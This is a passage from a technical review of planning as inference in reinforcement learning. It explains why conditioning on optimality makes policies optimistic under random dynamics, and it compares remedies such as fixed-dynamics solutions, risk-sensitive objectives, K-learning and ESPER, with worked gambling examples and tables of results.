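The variational family here already contains every policy, so the gap is not the usual approximation error that a richer family would shrink. It remains because winning gambles make up 83% of the posterior's trajectories but at most 10% of any policy's, even one that always gambles. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the general limit that no policy can give a trajectory a probability above ε if it contains a transition of probability ε. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) similarly notes that in a random environment, the maximum-entropy distribution over whole paths may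 not factor into a policy and the true dynamics, of which only the policy can be changed.

An agent that copies the posterior's action probabilities gambles with probability 0.848, but 90% of its gambles lose, and the posterior gives almost no probability to losing gambles. The agent's KL divergence to the posterior is 2.65, higher than the prior policy's 1.89.

With deterministic dynamics, the posterior belongs to the variational family, so the gap is zero and the two methods give the same policy.

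### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so which distribution is closest to the posterior depends on the direction of the divergence. Minimising KL(q‖p(τ|O = 1)) over the family with fixed dynamics gives the policy above, while minimising KL(p(τ|O = 1)‖q) over the same family gives the action posterior.

The proof is short. Written out, the second divergence is the posterior average of log p(τ|O = 1) − log q(τ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and neither do the environment's factors in q. The part that does depend on it is

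−E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ], averaged over the trajectory posterior

This is the loss for predicting the posterior's actions from its states. In each state, the policy that minimises it takes each action as often as the posterior does, with probability p(a|s, O = 1).

| Policy | Probability of gambling | KL(q‖posterior) | KL(posterior‖q) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-dynamics solution | 0.198 | **1.66** | 2.80 | 0.72 |
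| Prior policy | 0.500 | 1.89 | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| Action posterior | 0.848 | 2.65 | **1.82** | −0.19 |

Bold marks the smallest value that any policy can reach in each direction. The first direction averages over the policy's own trajectories, so it heavily penalizes losing gambles, which are common under the true dynamics and rare in the posterior. The second averages over the posterior's trajectories, most of which are winning gambles. Since only a tenth of q's gambles win, q has to gamble more often to give winning gambles more probability.

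The first direction is an information projection and the second is a moment projection. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) predicts the same split, with "cost-averse" policies from the first and "reward-chasing" policies from the second. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) notes that planning as inference normally uses the information projection, and that the moment projection is intractable for planning problems in general. But supervised training on successful trajectories approximates the moment projection from samples.

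Fixing the dynamics is therefore only part of the remedy. The action posterior is also subject to the real dynamics when an agent runs it, and it is the best policy under those dynamics by the second measure.

### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) reached the same recursion without optimality variables in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, by considering what an agent can know when it acts. They wanted to model someone's decisions from demonstrations, but many policies fit the demonstrations equally well. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the policy to choose is the one that adds the least beyond the evidence. Applying the principle is difficult here because it requires defining the entropy of the actions when the agent observes states one at a time.

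The ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the states lets each action depend on all the states, including later ones:

P(A|S) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | S₁,…,S_T, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

The causally conditioned probability stops at the present:

P(A‖S) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

Causal entropy is the average of −log P(A‖S). It is never smaller than the conditional entropy, which also conditions on future states, because knowing the future can only reduce uncertainty about the actions. Ziebart and colleagues maximise causal entropy while holding the environment's dynamics fixed at their true distribution, and require the policy to match the demonstrator's average values on chosen features. The solution is the expected-value recursion, with a weighted sum of the features as the reward.

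By contrast, an earlier maximum entropy method weights whole trajectories by their exponentiated reward and then sums over future states. This sum puts the average inside the logarithm, as the log-mean-exp backup does.

The gamble is worth more if the agent sees the draw before it chooses. With β = 1, it then gambles with probability 0.98 when the draw is a winner and 0.12 when it is a loser, and earns 1.18 on average. The best bound rises from 0.53 to 0.82. Under exact conditioning, the value of the original problem is 2.19, well above the bound with foresight, because exact conditioning lets the agent change the odds of the draw as well as see it.

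Even when the dynamics are held fixed, an agent can still be drawn to chance if it is rewarded for the wrong entropy. The *Primer* splits the entropy of a trajectory distribution into the causal entropy of the actions and the entropy of the transitions, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". An agent rewarded for the total is rewarded for the environment's randomness as well as its own. In the example, the draw has an entropy of 0.33, which raises the value of gambling from −0.4 to −0.07. The agent then gambles with probability 0.25 instead of 0.20, although its beliefs about the odds are correct. The KL form avoids this because it measures randomness relative to p₀, which contains the same draws.

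Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss when the states appear one by one, a guarantee that the earlier method lacks. To test the approach, they generated five imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover, each 100 steps long, and learned a cost function from them. A controller built on the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, while one from a competing method, maximum margin planning, did poorly. This is evidence that the approach copes with imperfect demonstrators, but it doesn't isolate the value of the causal restriction, because the two methods differ in more than their treatment of future states.

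The definition has stayed the same since. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very many players and explains "causal" as conditioning each action only on past states, not on future information.

### Repeating the update

One pass of the recursion leaves the agent gambling a fifth of the time, because the policy stays near its prior. Rawlik and colleagues show how to remove the remaining gambling. If only deterministic policies are allowed, minimising KL(q‖p(τ|O = 1)) is the original control problem with an extra cost of −β log π₀(a|s) for each action. A uniform prior makes that cost the same for all actions, so the solution is the ordinary optimal policy, which in the example always plays safe. This problem is as hard to solve as the original, though. Allowing random policies gives a closed-form solution,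 but that solution is the softened policy.

Their scheme applies the closed-form solution repeatedly, using the latest policy as the new prior each time. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by e^−1.4 ≈ 0.25. The probability of gambling falls from 0.5 to 0.198, 0.057 and 0.015, and the average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.72, 0.92 and 0.98. For problems with a finite number of steps, they prove that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next and converges to the minimum, provided that the first policy gives every action nonzero probability. After N rounds, the average cost of the policies so far exceeds that of any given policy by at most β/N times that policy's KL divergence from the first policy.

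They also study the same loop with the action posterior in place of the constrained solution. This loop also converges, but to the policy that maximises the exponential utility. At β = 1, the probability of gambling rises from 0.5 to 0.848, 0.969 and then 0.994, while the average reward falls towards −0.4. Repetition removes the prior's influence in both loops, so in the second the prior no longer masks the optimism bias.

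The result of the second loop depends on β. Rawlik and colleagues point out that its objective approaches the ordinary expected cost as β grows, so repeated exact inference can come close to the right policy. At β = 5, the log-mean-exp value of the gamble is 0.04, below the safe payment of 1, and twenty rounds reduce the probability of gambling to 0.02. This method can use existing software for exact inference, but it requires many small steps and a β large enough for the size of the gambles.

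### Does the constraint belong to the model?

Levine derives the fixed-dynamics solution but calls it "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the convenient framework of probabilistic graphical models. The complaint is reasonable, because conditioning on optimality was supposed to produce the policy by itself, but it also changes the dynamics, and this solution has to add a constraint to prevent that.

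He replies that the solution is the closest match to the trajectory posterior when the agent can change its policy but not the dynamics. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* and Rawat take the same view, and Rawat calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

The gamble shows why some such addition is unavoidable. Suppose that winning or losing were a second choice of the agent's, and that it habitually chose to win one time in ten. The three trajectories, their rewards, their prior probabilities and their weights would not change, so neither would the posterior. But the posterior would now be right, because the agent could choose to win 97.8% of its gambles and would earn 4.28 on average. A rule that receives only the probabilities and rewards must give the same result for both problems, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The problems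 differ in which factors the agent controls, which the joint distribution does not specify.

Ziebart and colleagues build the constraint that the dynamics stay fixed into the model with influence diagrams, a notation from decision analysis that has separate symbols for decisions and uncertain events. The constraint then stops looking like an outside intervention. But the calculation is no longer plain conditioning on an observed event, so this answers the objection that the constraint is arbitrary more fully than it restores the original idea of deriving a policy by conditioning on optimality.

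The argument from what the agent controls also doesn't determine the direction of the divergence, because the action posterior keeps the true dynamics too. The reason to choose KL(q‖p(τ|O = 1)) is that minimising it maximises average reward minus a KL penalty. Starting from that objective gives the same recursion without any mention of optimality. Within each state, the policy still has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior times a weight, normalised. But when an action has random results, the weight exp(Q/β) is no longer the probability of O = 1 given that action.

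## Other inference rules for planning, and the range from risk-seeking to risk-averse

Conditioning on O = 1 and reading off the action probabilities is one of several calculations called "planning as inference". *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) puts these calculations into one scheme and adds a new type, planning inference. Each type maximizes a score over distributions q on trajectories, and the scores differ only in the term that measures randomness.

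### One score with different entropy terms

The shared part of the score is the average under q of log p + λR, where p is the probability of the initial state and the transitions given the actions, and R is the total reward. Because λ multiplies the reward, it plays the same role as 1/β. Each type then adds its own entropy term, H, and divides the sum by λ.

| Type of inference | Quantity it finds, before taking the logarithm | Entropy term at each step |
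|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Sum of p × exp(λR) over all trajectories | H(s',a\|s) |
| Planning | Largest average of exp(λR) that any policy can reach | H(s'\|s,a) |
| Marginal MAP | Largest average of exp(λR) that any list of actions fixed in advance can reach | H(s',a\|s) − H(a) |
| MAP (maximum a posteriori) | Largest p × exp(λR) of any single trajectory | 0 |

Every type except MAP also includes the entropy of the initial state. The marginal term splits into H(a|s) + H(s'|s,a), so marginal inference gives credit for random actions as well as random outcomes. Planning inference gives no credit for random actions, and its best policy takes the best action in each state.

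For any q, the entropy terms rank the scores, from lowest to highest, as MAP, marginal MAP, planning, and marginal. Marginal inference as used in the earlier sections also has a uniform prior over actions, which subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions at each step and puts its score at or below that of marginal MAP.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows its starting state, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all reach the same value, because the best plan is a single trajectory, which has no entropy to weight. This justifies the common practice of planning by MAP in deterministic problems. Marginal inference gives a higher value than the other three without the uniform prior, and a value no higher than theirs with it.

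In the example from the earlier sections, the safe action gives a reward of 1, and the gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. All of these types of inference favor the gamble when λ = 1. MAP selects the trajectory in which the gamble wins, which has value 5 − log 10 = 2.70. Marginal MAP and planning inference both value gambling at 2.72, so they always gamble. Marginal inference gives 2.88 without the action prior and 2.19 with it, and gambles with probability 0.848 either way. Planning inference is exact for the exponential utility, and it chooses the safe action only when λ is small enough.

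### Separate prices for actions and luck

In an appendix, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give the randomness of the policy its own coefficient, which here can be β. With a uniform prior policy, their score then equals, up to a constant,

E_q[R] − β × KL(actions) − (1/λ) × KL(outcomes)

The first KL term measures how far q's action probabilities depart from the prior policy. The second measures how far its initial state and transitions depart from the true ones. One can read β as the penalty for departing from the prior policy and 1/λ as the penalty for assuming luckier outcomes than the true dynamics give.

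Exact conditioning sets the two penalties equal. The fixed-dynamics solution keeps β finite and lets λ go to zero, which makes the penalty for assuming lucky transitions infinite. Planning inference sets β to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward, does the same and also lets λ go to zero.

This helps with a claim in the same appendix that seems to contradict the optimism bias. It says that marginal inference is exact, however random the dynamics, for a generalised form of maximum-entropy planning with the objective

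(1/λ) log E[exp(λ(R − β Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)))]

provided that β = 1/λ. The claim is correct, but this objective still has a finite price of luck, so it is risk-seeking. It also fails to single out a policy, because the policy's action probabilities cancel when β = 1/λ. In the gamble with λ = 1, a policy that gambles half the time and one that gambles one time in a hundred both score 2.88.

The objective does choose a policy when β is slightly below 1/λ. In the gamble, the best policy then weights each action by its average of exp(λR), raised to the power 1/(βλ). With λ = 1, it gambles with probability 0.969 at β = 0.5 and 0.850 at β = 0.99, and this probability approaches the action posterior's 0.848 as β approaches 1. The value and the trajectory posterior are exact, but that is no reason to prefer the resulting policy if the aim is a high average reward.

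### Plans that cannot react

Under random dynamics, MAP and marginal MAP also wrongly plan as if the agent had to commit to its actions in advance. Suppose an agent can collect 0.8 at once, or walk to a panel where a light turns red or green with equal probability and earn 1 by pressing the button of the same colour. The panel is worth 1 to an agent that looks at the light. An agent that fixes its actions in advance presses the right button only half the time, so marginal MAP takes the 0.8.

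This comes from the entropy terms. The marginal MAP term equals the planning term minus the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state. Marginal MAP therefore penalizes plans that react to what happens. MAP has the same limitation, and it also scores a plan by a single trajectory instead of averaging over the possible outcomes.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a seven-step problem to test this. An agent has to finish at the goal, which is one of six locations. A knob starts at its highest setting, which lets the agent reach the goal from any other location in one move, but the right move depends on the location. At the lowest setting, any move from another location leads to the goal. Moving off the goal or turning the knob sends the agent to a random other location. Finishing at the goal earns 1 if the knob is still at its highest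 setting and 0.33 otherwise.

Their planning method leaves the knob alone, waits, and moves to the goal on the last step for a reward of 1. A marginal MAP planner uses its first five moves to turn the knob down and gets a reward of 0.33. Although it replans at every step, it compares only fixed sequences of actions, so it doesn't take into account that its location will be known later. A perfect MAP planner gets an average reward of about 0.13.

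In larger problems, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables that make up the state. Value belief propagation approximates planning inference in these problems by passing messages between the variables. In 5,000 small, randomly generated problems, it did better than exact MAP and exact marginal MAP when the dynamics were very random, and worse than both when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. In six domains from a 2011 planning competition, it had a clear advantage over the strongest marginal MAP planner in the two most random domains and was competitive in the other four. None of the competition domains was as random as the small problems where its advantage was largest, so the evidence for highly random problems comes from artificial cases.

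### A dial for risk

When λ is negative, (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] is below the average reward because bad outcomes dominate the expectation. An agent that maximises it is risk-averse.

*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* obtains the whole range from one variational problem. The policy is free and the dynamics are fixed, as in the fixed-dynamics solution, but a Rényi divergence replaces the KL divergence to the trajectory posterior. The Rényi divergence of order k is

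D_k(q‖p) = (1/(k − 1)) log Σₓ q(x)ᵏ p(x)¹⁻ᵏ

and it approaches KL(q‖p) as k approaches 1. With β = 1 and a uniform prior, minimising the divergence of order 1 − λ is the same as maximising the generalised maximum-entropy objective given above, with β fixed at 1 and λ free to take any value below 1. (The paper uses η = −λ and works with costs.) The best policy comes from a backward recursion in which λ appears only in the rule for next states:

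Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λV(s'))]

The soft maximum over actions stays the same for every λ. The gamble shows what the dial does:

| λ | Order of the divergence | Value of gambling | Probability of gambling | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | 2.72 | 0.848 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.534 | 0.25 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 1 | −0.40 | 0.198 | 0.72 |
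| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.80 | 0.142 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.89 | 0.131 | 0.82 |

The action posterior is at one end of the allowed range of λ, and the fixed-dynamics solution is at λ = 0. The risk-averse policies earn more here only because the gamble is bad. If the gamble gave a reward of 5 half the time, it would average 2. The risk-neutral policy would then gamble with probability 0.73 and earn 1.73 on average, while the policy with λ = −1 would gamble with probability 0.21 and earn 1.21.

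When the dynamics are deterministic, the same policy is best for every λ, even though that policy is random. Under this policy, r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + V(s') equals V(s) for every action, so the objective's total is the same on every trajectory and there is no risk to seek or avoid.

To use the objective for learning, the paper modifies soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy. The modified algorithm fits exponentials of the values, which it can estimate from samples without bias. The agent learned to swing up a simulated pendulum of length 1 and was then tested on lengths of 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. All settings of λ did about equally well during training. On the longer pendulums, the more risk-averse policies lost less performance, and only the policy with λ = −0.02 kept nearly the same distribution of costs. The ordinary risk-neutral policy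 developed a second cluster of very high-cost episodes at length 1.5.

This agrees with the known result that risk-averse control without an entropy term is robust to changes in the system, but the test used only one environment and one selected policy for each setting. Learning also failed when λ was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the exponentials became numerically unstable. The workable range depends on the scale of the costs, so users have to find it again for each problem.

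### Learning a lucky or an unlucky world

Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, avoid fitting exponentials by learning the tilted dynamics explicitly. Their aim is to maximise (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], with no term for the randomness of the policy. (They write the risk parameter as 1/λ, so the values below are conversions.)

The algorithm, rsVAC, first trains neural networks to predict transitions and rewards from recorded experience. A second set of networks then learns a tilted version of each. If λ is positive, the tilted version raises the expected reward, with a penalty of 1/λ per unit of KL divergence from the first set. If λ is negative, it lowers the expected reward, with a KL penalty that limits the pessimism. Finally, a standard actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy together with estimates of its value, trains on experience generated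 by the tilted networks, with the KL adjustment included in the rewards. Because rsVAC also tilts the rewards, it responds to randomness in an action's reward even when the next state is certain, which earlier methods of this kind ignored.

An example with three actions shows how the agent's choice depends on λ. The first action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, the second pays 4 or nothing with equal probability, and the third always pays 1. The second has the highest average payoff, 2, and the agent chooses it when λ is between about −0.61 and 0.19. The agent chooses the riskier first action when λ is higher and the certain payoff of the third when λ is lower.

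In a grid world with a cliff, the risk-seeking policy (λ = 1) took the shortest route and sometimes fell, while the risk-averse one (λ = −2) took a longer route that never went near the edge. Granados and colleagues also tested a square arena where the reward for leaving through the bottom grows towards the corners, up to 100, and leaving through a side carries a penalty of 100. The agent mostly finished close to the side walls with λ = 0.5, mostly stayed near the middle with λ = −0.5, and mostly finished in between with λ = 0.01.

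The largest tests used three simulated robots with a region where each step adds random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The noise doesn't change the average reward, so only a risk-averse agent has a reason to avoid the region. Over ten runs per method, rsVAC learned to avoid it and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse algorithms. These results support using rsVAC to control risk in problems too large for exact calculation. They are weaker evidence for its risk-seeking side, because the robot tests didn't compare algorithms on risk-seeking.

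### Luck and ignorance

All of these methods treat the probabilities as known once the agent has a model of them. An agent that is still learning is also uncertain about the probabilities themselves. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and they call uncertainty about outcomes with known probabilities aleatoric. Trying an action reduces epistemic uncertainty but has no effect on aleatoric uncertainty.

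In the ten-round version of the gamble, playing safe every time earns 10. If each round has a fresh one-in-ten draw, each gamble earns 1.4 less on average than playing safe, and the agent learns nothing from trying it. If a single draw settles all ten rounds, the agent can gamble once, continue if it wins, and play safe if it loses. This earns 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 8 = 12.2 on average. The log-mean-exp backup assigns the first gamble a value of 2.72 in both cases, but this optimism is useful only when a single draw settles every round and at least five rounds remain.

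O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the usual framework ignores the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Their objection covers the fixed-dynamics solution, which they examine as soft Q-learning, an algorithm that applies the expected-value backup to the agent's current estimates. Their test problem has N actions with fixed rewards. The first action gives a reward of 1, the second gives either 2 or −2, and the rest give 0.999. The agent knows everything except the reward of the second action, and considers the two possibilities equally likely.

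The sensible approach is to try the second action once. The agent then knows which case it is in, and its regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best action, is 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. Soft Q-learning rarely tries the second action because it uses that action's average reward, which is 0. With N = 100 and β = 1, it tries the action in about one episode in 270. Lowering β to 0.1, which ought to make the agent pursue reward harder, reduces this to one in 2.2 million. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to N at the best setting, where the agent chooses almost at random, and typically grows exponentially at other settings.

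Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs before each episode and acts optimally for that world. Its expected regret here is 2, the average of two cases. If the second action's reward is 2, the agent passes it up once on average before trying it, for a regret of 1. If the reward is −2, the agent tries it once, for a regret of 3.

### K-learning and its successor

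The remedy that O'Donoghue and colleagues propose, K-learning, keeps the soft maximum over actions but adds a bonus for ignorance. In the notation used here, its recursion is

K(s,a) = E[r(s,a)] + σ²/(2β n(s,a)) + Σₛ′ E[p(s'|s,a)] V(s')

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(K(s,a)/β)

and the policy is proportional to exp(K(s,a)/β). The expectations are over the agent's beliefs, n(s,a) counts how often it has tried the action in that state, and σ is a constant that also covers uncertainty about the transitions. The value of β follows a set schedule.

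K-learning's bonus has the same form as the variance premium in the log-mean-exp backup, Var/(2β), with σ²/n in place of the variance. Since σ²/n is roughly the variance of an estimate based on n observations, the bonus disappears as the agent gains experience. K-learning takes a plain average over next states, so it is optimistic about what the agent doesn't know but neutral about chance outcomes.

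In the test problem, K-learning can apply the log-mean-exp directly to the unknown reward. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, this raises the value of the second action from 0 to 1.93, and the agent tries it in the first episode with probability 0.99. Its regret in the experiment was at most 2.2, regardless of the number of actions.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove a bound on KL(p*‖π), where p* is the probability that each action is best and π is K-learning's policy. This direction of the divergence is infinite if the policy never takes an action that might be best, so the bound guarantees that K-learning tries every such action. The same direction led to the action posterior's bad gambles when the odds were known.

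A harder test, DeepSea, starts the agent in the top left corner of a grid, where it moves down one row at each step and chooses to go left or right. Moving right incurs a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right every time. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning did not, and versions with neural networks showed the same pattern. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms from the usual framework can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. Their objection therefore limits where the fixed-dynamics solution applies.

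*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* describes another problem, which affects even an agent with correct beliefs about each action. In its example, an agent moves along a chain of states and can leave at any point for a reward of 0. Each step has a very small negative reward, and reaching the end gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. At every state, continuing has a one-half chance of being the best action. An agent that continues with that probability at each of twenty states reaches the end about once in a million episodes. Soft Q-learning has the same problem.

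In both possible worlds, the agent should either leave at once or go all the way, so leaving halfway is never optimal. The paper therefore conditions each choice on the earlier choices having been optimal. The agent then starts down the chain half the time and always finishes once it starts, so it needs two episodes on average to reach the end, as Thompson sampling does.

Calculating these conditional probabilities exactly is usually intractable, so the paper approximates them with a method called VAPOR. It rests on a bound. If P is the probability that the best policy takes a given action in a given state, the expected reward of that action, supposing that the best policy does take it, is at most

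mean reward + σ √(−2 log P)

Here σ measures the agent's uncertainty about the action's average reward and can differ for each state and action. An action with an even chance of being on the best path gets a bonus of up to 1.18σ, and one with a 1% chance gets up to 3.03σ, because the unlikely action's average reward would have to exceed the agent's estimate by more for it to be best. VAPOR chooses the probabilities that maximise the total of these bounds, and in the chain it goes straight to the end in the first episode. If the agent already knows the odds of a gamble, it also knows the average reward, so σ is zero and the gamble gets no bonus however widely its payoffs vary.

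## The same bias in policies trained on successful trajectories

The methods so far calculate a policy from a reward function and the probability of each outcome. An agent that has only a record of past episodes can instead learn to imitate the successful ones. The record then takes the place of the prior distribution over trajectories, and success takes the place of O = 1. Supervised training on the successful episodes approximates the moment projection, so the learned policy approaches an action posterior and inherits its optimism.

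### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned learning uses the whole record. It labels each step with the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, and trains a model to predict the action from the state and the label. To use the model, the operator enters a high return as the label and takes the predicted action. Decision Transformer, the 2021 method that made the approach popular, uses the same kind of neural network as language models and reads the recent labels, states and actions as one sequence. After each step, Rawat explains, the operator subtracts the reward just received from the requested return and runs the model again. A later method, RvS, gives a small network only the current state and the requested return. It matched Decision Transformer on most tasks in a standard benchmark, which suggests to Rawat that the conditioning matters more than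 the transformer.

Much of the appeal of both methods is that they don't estimate the value of an action, since value estimates are often unstable. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 54.2 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong value-based method, and 47.7 for plain imitation of the recorded actions. But Paster, McIlraith and Ba (*You Can't Count on Luck*, 2022) point out that most benchmarks of this kind are deterministic or nearly so, which hides any effect of luck.

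The effect is easy to derive. Let π₀ be the policy that collected the record and g the requested return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the learned policy is

π(a|s,g) = π₀(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

where P(g|s,a) is the probability that the return comes to g after action a, with π₀ making the later choices. This is the formula for the action posterior, with the event "the return was g" in place of O = 1. P(g|s,a) counts every way of reaching g, by good choices or by good luck.

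Suppose the training data comes from an agent that chose with equal probability between a sure reward of 1 and the gamble that returns 5 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. A return of 5 appears only in episodes where the gamble won. Conditioning on a return of 5 therefore produces a policy that always gambles and earns −0.4 on average, while conditioning on 1 produces a policy that always takes the sure reward. Conditioning on the highest return in the data gives the same policy as the action posterior when β approaches zero.

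### Gambling and driving on luck

Paster and colleagues show that the policy can fail even when the requested return isn't high. Their gambling task has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of these gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its other outcomes must average −6.

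A user who wants the safe payment might ask for a return of 1. All the safe choices in the record returned 1, and so did half the choices of this gamble, so the gamble accounts for a third of the episodes that match the request. The policy copies that proportion and earns

(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 ≈ −0.17

although one of its actions guarantees 1. Collecting more data only fixes the proportion of one third more precisely. Paster and colleagues saw the same thing in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. Going from 5% of a five-million-step record to all of it did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

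Searching for good trajectories in a learned model has the same weakness. Trajectory Transformer, a 2021 method related to Decision Transformer, generates possible continuations and keeps those with the highest predicted return. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one action leads to 10 or −10 and another to 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The search chooses the first action because it can reach 10, even though it averages 0 and the second averages 5.

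Villaflor and colleagues tested the consequences in a toy driving task. A car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds, earning reward for distance travelled and losing 100 if it crashes. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop before the 70-metre mark; otherwise it speeds away. The following car can't tell which will happen. The training data comes from controllers that range from cautious to reckless.

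| Method | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return on record | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| SPLT Transformer, from Villaflor and colleagues | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the record | 78.6 | 100% |

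When conditioned on the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked, because only episodes in which that car sped away had produced a return that high. A lower target return prevented the crashes but made the policy drive too cautiously when the road was clear. Villaflor and colleagues could find a good target only by trial, and they describe the best value as arbitrary.

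Their own method, SPLT Transformer, trains one model of the driver's behaviour and a separate one of the surroundings. It combines up to 16 behaviours with up to 16 responses and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. This removes the optimism by choosing the risk-averse end of the range described in the previous section. The rule suits driving, but it would make an agent turn down a very good bet because of one unlikely bad outcome.

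The pattern is weaker in the CARLA driving simulator. On routes through an unfamiliar town in dense traffic, Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest return succeeded 92.0% of the time, plain imitation 95.3%, SPLT Transformer 96.3%, and Implicit Q-Learning, a value-based method, 99.0%. Decision Transformer's success rate varied by about seven points between training runs, so its gap to imitation may be due to chance. On a harder set of routes, Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target return scored 70.4 and SPLT Transformer 68.5. The toy task is therefore better evidence of the bias than the realistic ones.

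Rawat's survey includes a simulation in which random outcomes did little harm. A retailer has 30 perishable units to sell over 20 periods with random demand. Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of what the best policy earns, RvS 97.0%, and plain imitation 96.8%, so neither conditioned method improved much on imitation. Both were asked for a return of about 184, which they could reach without unusually favorable demand because the best policy averages 192. The prices in the training data were also already close to optimal. When those prices were almost random, both methods fell to 86%, while imitation stayed above 95%.

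### Which returns a policy can deliver

A requested return is useful if the policy then achieves it. Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if the policy that conditions on it always reaches it. They assume that the model has learned the record's action probabilities exactly, that it sees the whole history, and that the goal occurs in the record. Under these assumptions, a goal is consistently achievable if and only if

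p(sₜ | s₀,a₀,…,aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀,a₀,…,aₜ₋₁, goal reached)

for every step. In other words, learning that an episode reached the goal must not change the odds of any of the environment's moves, which means that conditioning on the goal must leave the dynamics untilted. A return of 5 fails this test, because learning that the return was 5 raises the gamble's chance of winning from 0.1 to 1. The goal "took the safe action" passes. So does "gambled", since the test asks whether a policy can deliver a goal and not whether the goal is worth having.

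Brandfonbrener and colleagues ask how much goes wrong when the environment is only slightly random. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and make three assumptions:

- For every starting state, the requested return occurs in the record with probability at least α.
- At every step, the reward and next state differ from a fixed, predictable result with probability at most ε.
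- The requested return falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

The average return then falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². If ε is zero and the requested return equals the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

Because of the factor 1/α, requesting a rare return is risky even when there is little randomness. In one of their examples, one arm always pays 1 − ε, another pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing, and the data contain both equally often. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always picks the second arm. With ε = 0.1, it earns 0.1 on average, while the first arm would have earned 0.9. A return of 1 occurs in only 5% of the data, so ε/α is 2 and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Requesting 0.9 would fix this case, but the user would have to know that 0.9 is the best a policy can reliably earn.

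The first assumption is hard to meet even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem in which the requests that lead to the better first action match at most one episode in 10^(H/2), or one in ten billion for a 20-step episode. A value-based method doesn't need to see a complete good episode, because it can combine transitions from different episodes, which is known as stitching. Return-conditioned learning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data.

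### Taking the luck out of the label

The theorem of Paster and colleagues also suggests a remedy, which is to condition on something that depends only on the agent's choices. Their method, ESPER, works in three phases:

1. A neural network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. One training signal rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, and another penalises clusters that help to predict the environment's next state. Without the first signal, the network could satisfy the second by putting every trajectory in the same cluster.
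2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling task, a suitable clustering groups trajectories by action. All gambles of one kind then get the same label, whether they won or lost, and only the safe action gets the label 1.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and CQL on the gambling task, 2048 and Connect Four. In 2048, the agent earns 1 for making a tile worth 128. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to use the rightmost column 20% of the time. Part of the data comes from a policy that always plays in that column, so some of the recorded wins depended on the opponent not playing there. The average return cannot exceed 1 in any of the tasks.

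| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
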